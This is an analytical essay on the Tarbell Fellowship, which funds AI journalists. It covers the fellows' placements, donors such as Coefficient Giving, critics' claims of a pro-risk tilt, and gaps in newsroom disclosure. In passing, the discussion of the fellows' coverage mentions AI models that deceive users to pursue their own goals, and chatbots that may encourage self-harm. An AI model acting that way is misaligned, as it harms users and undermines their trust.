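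The 42% covers more than one cohort. The 2025 fellows had not finished, so the alumni were probably the five or seven people from 2023 and the seven or eight from 2024, or 12 to 15 in total. Within that range, only five out of 12 rounds to 42%. Twelve is also the sum of the five full-time fellows of 2023 and the *Examiner*'s count of seven for 2024. That could be a coincidence. If it isn't, and the two 2023 fellows hired by *TIME* and Semafor were among the five successes, up to three of the five came from the 2024 cohort.

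The table applies both measures to the latest known positions of the five identifiable fellows.

| Fellow | Latest known position | Job at a leading outlet (the 42% measure) | AI coverage at a large newsroom (the forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pillay | Tarbell-supported fellow at *TIME*, 2026 | No, if he is on an extension | Yes for now, if Tarbell's funding does not rule him out |
| Drew | Tarbell fellow at The Information, 2025 | No, if he was on an extension | Doubtful, because a subscription site may have too few readers |
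| Frazier | University of Texas, and senior editor at Lawfare | Possibly, through Lawfare | Doubtful, because Lawfare is a specialist site |
| Mulligan | Investor at Rainfall Ventures | No | No |
| Bye | Independent writer | No | No |

Only Frazier might count towards the 42%, so any other successes from 2024 must be fellows whose names are not public or whose jobs changed after their profiles were written. Booth and Wulff Wold have reporting jobs at host newsrooms, so they would also count if they were fellows after all. Booth would then be the cohort's best candidate for meeting the forecast.

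Neither measure accounts for what the fellows would have done without Tarbell. Frazier was already a law professor working on AI risk when Lawfare took him on, and he might well have ended up in Texas anyway. The evidence that Tarbell made a difference is stronger for Pillay, because the fellowship was still supporting his work at *TIME* well after the planned nine months. But the magazine has not yet had to decide whether to pay for that work itself.

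## The dispute over who pays for AI journalism, 2025 and 2026

Public criticism of the Tarbell Fellowship began in late 2025, after a year of rapid growth. Tarbell took 16 fellows that year, about twice as many as in 2024, and placed some at much larger outlets, including NBC News and Bloomberg. In August 2025 Open Philanthropy, soon to become Coefficient Giving, gave Tarbell $2.888 million, nearly three times its 2023 grant. By late 2025 the Tarbell Center had, by its own count, supported more than 50 journalists through fellowships, grants and residencies.

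Pay rose too. The 2025 fellows could get up to $50,000 for nine months. For 2027–28, the Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* page lists salaries of $75,000 to $120,000, and $115,000 to $135,000 for senior fellows, who need at least seven years' experience. According to Trace, a database of AI safety grants, the Tarbell Center had received $26.0 million by November 2026, including $23.1 million (89%) from Coefficient Giving.

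Even sympathetic observers had doubts about this growth. Marcus Abramovitch, who donated in October 2025, worried that Tarbell wanted to expand extremely quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he had done few calculations. A month later the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz questioned whether reporters needed fellowships to cover AI, since he had no trouble finding articles about it. Tarbell had originally justified the programme by saying too few journalists covered AI.

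### The subpoena story

On 15 October 2025 NBC News published an article by its Tarbell fellow about OpenAI's subpoenas to nonprofits that had criticised it. At least seven had received them, according to the excerpt in *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), published by the San Francisco Foundation, itself a critic of OpenAI. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and intimidating. OpenAI had issued them in its legal battle with Elon Musk and suggested that the groups had some connection to him.

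Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety nonprofit Encode, had already made the accusation publicly on X the weekend before. Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*, reported on 14 October that OpenAI had served Calvin with two subpoenas in August, one for Encode and one for him personally. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the subpoenas as routine fact-finding. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, Calvin said the company wanted his communications about SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Encode had supported. Other journalists were already covering the dispute when the NBC fellow reported on it.

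OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter. As Tani reported for Semafor, the company pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story, was a Tarbell donor. NBC then added a disclosure to the article without announcing the change.

The institute's $150,000 was for reporting grants, not the fellowship, and is less than 1% of what Tarbell has received to date. That sum is unlikely to have shaped the article, but NBC should have disclosed it from the start so that readers could judge the connection for themselves.

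The Washington Examiner published its review of the fellowship in November, and Tani's article followed on 7 December. He described Tarbell as the latest front in a fight between accelerationists, who want AI developed quickly with few restrictions, and people who want more safeguards.

Semafor had itself taken on a Tarbell fellow in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani did not explain why, so little can be concluded from the episode.

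He thought the fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops" and understood why newsrooms short of money found them hard to resist. But with trust in the media at a record low, he wrote, editors "may want to think twice" about reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with an ideological point of view. He also asked a leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media for comment, but they declined because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

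### Anthropic and the $10 million fund

In 2026 critics began to focus more on Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. In June, The Dossier's polemic *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* identified Dustin Moskovitz as the Anthropic investor backing Tarbell and argued that Anthropic wants regulation because it would keep competitors out. *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, 2026), published by Fox News in August, also said that an Anthropic investor backed Tarbell. The *Washington Examiner* returned to the theme in September with *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

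This accusation is more conventional than the earlier one about effective altruism. A donor with shares in one AI company could profit from bad press about another, whatever he believes about human extinction. One way to test it would be to check whether fellows cover Anthropic more favourably than OpenAI. Tani said in general terms that some fellows had criticised both, but that does not show whether they treated the two companies equally.

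OpenAI's allies have also faced accusations about the media. In April 2026 Tyler Johnston, whose own organisation OpenAI had subpoenaed, investigated a news site called The Wire by Acutus. His Model Republic article, *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, describes an email to Encode from "Michael Chen", a reporter he could find no trace of. Johnston concluded that AI generated the site's articles, some of which attacked critics of the AI industry. He also found links between the site and Targeted Victory, a firm central to OpenAI's $125 million political operation, but these links don't prove that OpenAI ordered the articles.

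*AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October that Tarbell would launch a fund for newsrooms and other large reporting projects. The first grants were $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and $250,000 for NPR's Power and Influence team.

These are far larger than Tarbell's earlier reporting grants, which ranged from $1,000 to $20,000. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*, writes that the Center gave about $400,000 over the previous four years, less than the podcast alone will receive. That total must leave out most of the fellows' stipends, because those could have come to $800,000 for the 2025 cohort.

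### Who controls the stories

The critics' simplest claim is that donors steer the coverage. Crosson told Semafor that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". Naina Bajekal, Coefficient Giving's communications director and a former executive editor of *TIME*, said her organisation played no part in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, also said, though not on the record, that fellows answered to the newsrooms' editors.

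Everyone giving these assurances has an interest in the arrangement. But the critics have not produced an example of a donor changing a story, and The Dossier, the harshest of them, concedes that there is no public memo giving reporters specific orders. These donors would also be unlikely to order an argument like Frazier's for putting AI research before regulation.

Crosson now describes two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Neither deals with donors who are also sources. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. In recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell in September 2025, he wrote that several Tarbell journalists had contacted him for articles. He thought they prepared better and made far fewer factual errors than the average journalist, and said their questions were often critical.

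That is useful evidence of the fellows' competence, because Hobbhahn knows the research they were writing about. It also means someone the fellows interview has helped to fund their programme. Tarbell discloses donors who give more than $10,000, so its policy doesn't cover a gift of exactly that amount. Hobbhahn's recommendation is public anyway, but a gift from someone else the fellows interview might not be.

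### Who chooses the reporters

The Dossier's better argument is that a donor doesn't need to change a reporter's copy if it can choose which reporters get paid. The article applies this mainly to Tarbell's reporting grants, where a panel judges the applications and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Selection could matter more in the fellowship because Tarbell pays for most of a year's work instead of one story, although hosts can turn fellows down.

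Tarbell says on its website that it judges fellowship applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", as the Washington Examiner noted. Its calls for applications have not always matched that statement. The table compares four calls. The stated purpose for 2027–28 comes from *Tarbell Center fellowship applications are now open* (Roush, 2026).

| Cohort | Whom Tarbell wanted | What it hoped to achieve |
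| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | People with "a deep understanding of artificial intelligence" | Focus debate on the most important risks, promote policies and safety standards, hold AI companies to account |
| 2025 | People "concerned about the potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence" | Lead public debate, promote policies and safety standards, hold AI companies to account |
| 2026 | People "thinking deeply about the implications of transformative artificial intelligence" | Lead public debate, promote policies, hold AI companies to account |
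| 2027–28 | "journalists and subject-matter experts interested in covering artificial intelligence" | Give newsrooms the capacity to cover AI |

The 2025 wording is the hardest to reconcile with Tarbell's statement. It described the ideal applicant as concerned about risk but did not formally require that concern, and people who share it disagree about what to do. But an able reporter who thought the risks were exaggerated might reasonably have decided not to apply. Tarbell could then have judged every application fairly and still ended up with a cohort that leaned toward concern about risk.

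Tarbell posted its 2024 call for applications on the Effective Altruism Forum and presented journalism as a neglected way to reduce risks from AI, which probably affected who applied. But the call did not ask applicants to be concerned about those risks, so it would be wrong to judge the 2024 cohort by the wording Tarbell adopted a year later.

Tarbell dropped both the remark about neglect and the reference to safety standards from its 2026 call for applications. Applications closed on 7 January 2026, so the call probably went out around the time of the *Examiner* and Semafor articles. Tarbell may have been responding to criticism, or it may have wanted to attract more experienced journalists, since it also opened the programme to mid-career applicants. The still more neutral 2027–28 wording comes from Tarbell's website and a trade publication, whose readers are not mostly effective altruists.

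Measuring the selection effect would require knowing what the applicants thought about AI and whether Tarbell favoured those who shared its donors' concerns. Only Tarbell could supply that information. The calls show whom Tarbell hoped to attract, which is weaker evidence than knowing whom it rejected.

Even if applicants competed fairly, donors would still choose the subject that fellows cover. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a Tarbell fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. The fellow may have been an excellent and impartial reporter, but outside money gave NBC extra help covering AI while it cut staff elsewhere.

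### Whether the coverage leans towards risk

The *Examiner* based its claim of a tilt on the 2025 fellows' articles about safety and regulation. These included stories on chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, threats to sensitive data, deepfakes and AI models that mislead users to pursue their own goals. The paper also listed cheating, alleged bigotry in AI models and data centres' energy use.

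The paper did not give the number of articles reviewed or the share on each topic. It also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters. This is a serious gap, because journalists with no connection to Tarbell regularly write about most of these subjects. Models that deceive users to pursue their own ends are a central concern of AI safety researchers, but reporters can cover data centres and electricity bills without any interest in human extinction.

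The *Examiner* also mentioned that negative headlines attract more readers, as a reason to discount the fellows' positive stories. But this is also another explanation for the negative ones, since editors who want readers would have reason to run negative stories about AI even without Tarbell.

The paper does cite some positive coverage. In October 2025 the fellow at the *South China Morning Post* wrote about a Chinese technology company that reported more efficient research after adopting AI. A few days later the fellow covered a study suggesting that flattery from AI models could harm people's mental health. Covering both stories seems normal for a technology reporter.

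A fairer study would compare fellows with other AI reporters at the same outlets over the same months, and have readers classify the articles without seeing the bylines. If fellows wrote about catastrophic risk much more often, the critics would have evidence of a tilt, but the study would not show whether the fellows pitched those stories or their editors assigned them.

### What readers are told

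The critics have a stronger case on disclosure, because practice varies so much. NBC named both Tarbell and the Future of Life Institute, but only after OpenAI complained. Stories funded by Tarbell's reporting grants end with a line saying the Tarbell Center supported them. Bye names Open Philanthropy on her own website.

Briceno reported in August 2026 that *TIME* and The Verge did not disclose Tarbell's funding of their AI reporters. *TIME*'s author page for Pillay does mention the fellowship's support, which is consistent with Briceno's report if he meant the articles themselves. But few people read an author's biography before a story, and Pillay's does not include who funds Tarbell.

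Tarbell asks its partner newsrooms to disclose the support they receive. It could presumably make its funding conditional on disclosure on every article. That would take very little effort and would not give Tarbell any say over the reporting.

Naming Tarbell alone may not be enough. Richard Tofel, who used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica, argues in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that newsrooms should name the original source of money as well as any intermediary. He was writing about tools that newsrooms build with OpenAI's money, but the same reasoning applies to Tarbell, since a reader who has never heard of it learns more from the name of the donor behind 89% of its funding.

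### What other funders pay for

Tofel calls OpenAI the leading corporate supporter of American journalism. He estimates that it has given newsrooms $25 million in cash over the past few years, close to the total Tarbell has received from all its donors. He discloses that he occasionally consults for two of the organisations that distribute OpenAI's money, the Lenfest Institute and the American Journalism Project.

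Most of the money going through those two organisations pays for newsrooms to use AI rather than report on it. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft each gave the Lenfest Institute, which supports local journalism, $2.5 million in cash and $2.5 million in credits for their products. Each newsroom that received a grant would hire an AI fellow for two years, mainly to improve the business, according to MediaPost's *Newsrooms Receive AI Grants Funded By OpenAI and Microsoft*. *The Seattle Times* planned to use AI to sell advertising, according to Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024), and *The Minnesota Star Tribune* planned to experiment with summaries. OpenAI alone committed another $10 million in September 2026, half of it in credits, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026).

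The American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local newsrooms, received $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits from OpenAI in 2023. It used the partnership to set up a studio that helps newsrooms build AI products and workflows, and had made direct grants to 31 organisations by the time OpenAI renewed its support in July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026).

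Tarbell's arrangement carries the greater risk to coverage in one respect, because its fellows write about the subject that most concerns its funders, while a Lenfest fellow who improves advertising software does not decide how the newspaper covers OpenAI. But OpenAI's money can make a newspaper dependent on a company its reporters are supposed to investigate. Tofel suspects OpenAI also hopes its generosity will weaken support for regulation and taxes.

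The Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, is a closer comparison. Its AI Accountability Fellowship gives each journalist up to $25,000, plus training and mentoring, for ten months of reporting on AI's effects. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Center announced nine fellows for 2026–27 and accused big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and pushing "extinction narratives". It therefore also has a point of view, which conflicts with the priorities of Tarbell's donors.

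The Pulitzer Center also requires each fellow to make and carry out a plan for getting the findings to affected communities and policymakers. This brings its fellowship closer to advocacy than a Tarbell placement, in which the host's editors decide what to publish and the fellow has no duty to promote it afterward. The objection that Tarbell's funders hold views about AI would apply to the Pulitzer Center too.

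Tofel would not reject donors for their views. He is also less worried about individual philanthropists with AI fortunes than about AI companies, partly because he expects there to be many such donors with different motives. Tarbell does not yet have the protection of a wide range of donors. Coefficient Giving supplies most of its money, and Jaan Tallinn, the next largest donor, has given $2.1 million, or 8%. If Coefficient Giving withdrew, Tarbell would find it very hard to fund a programme of its present size.
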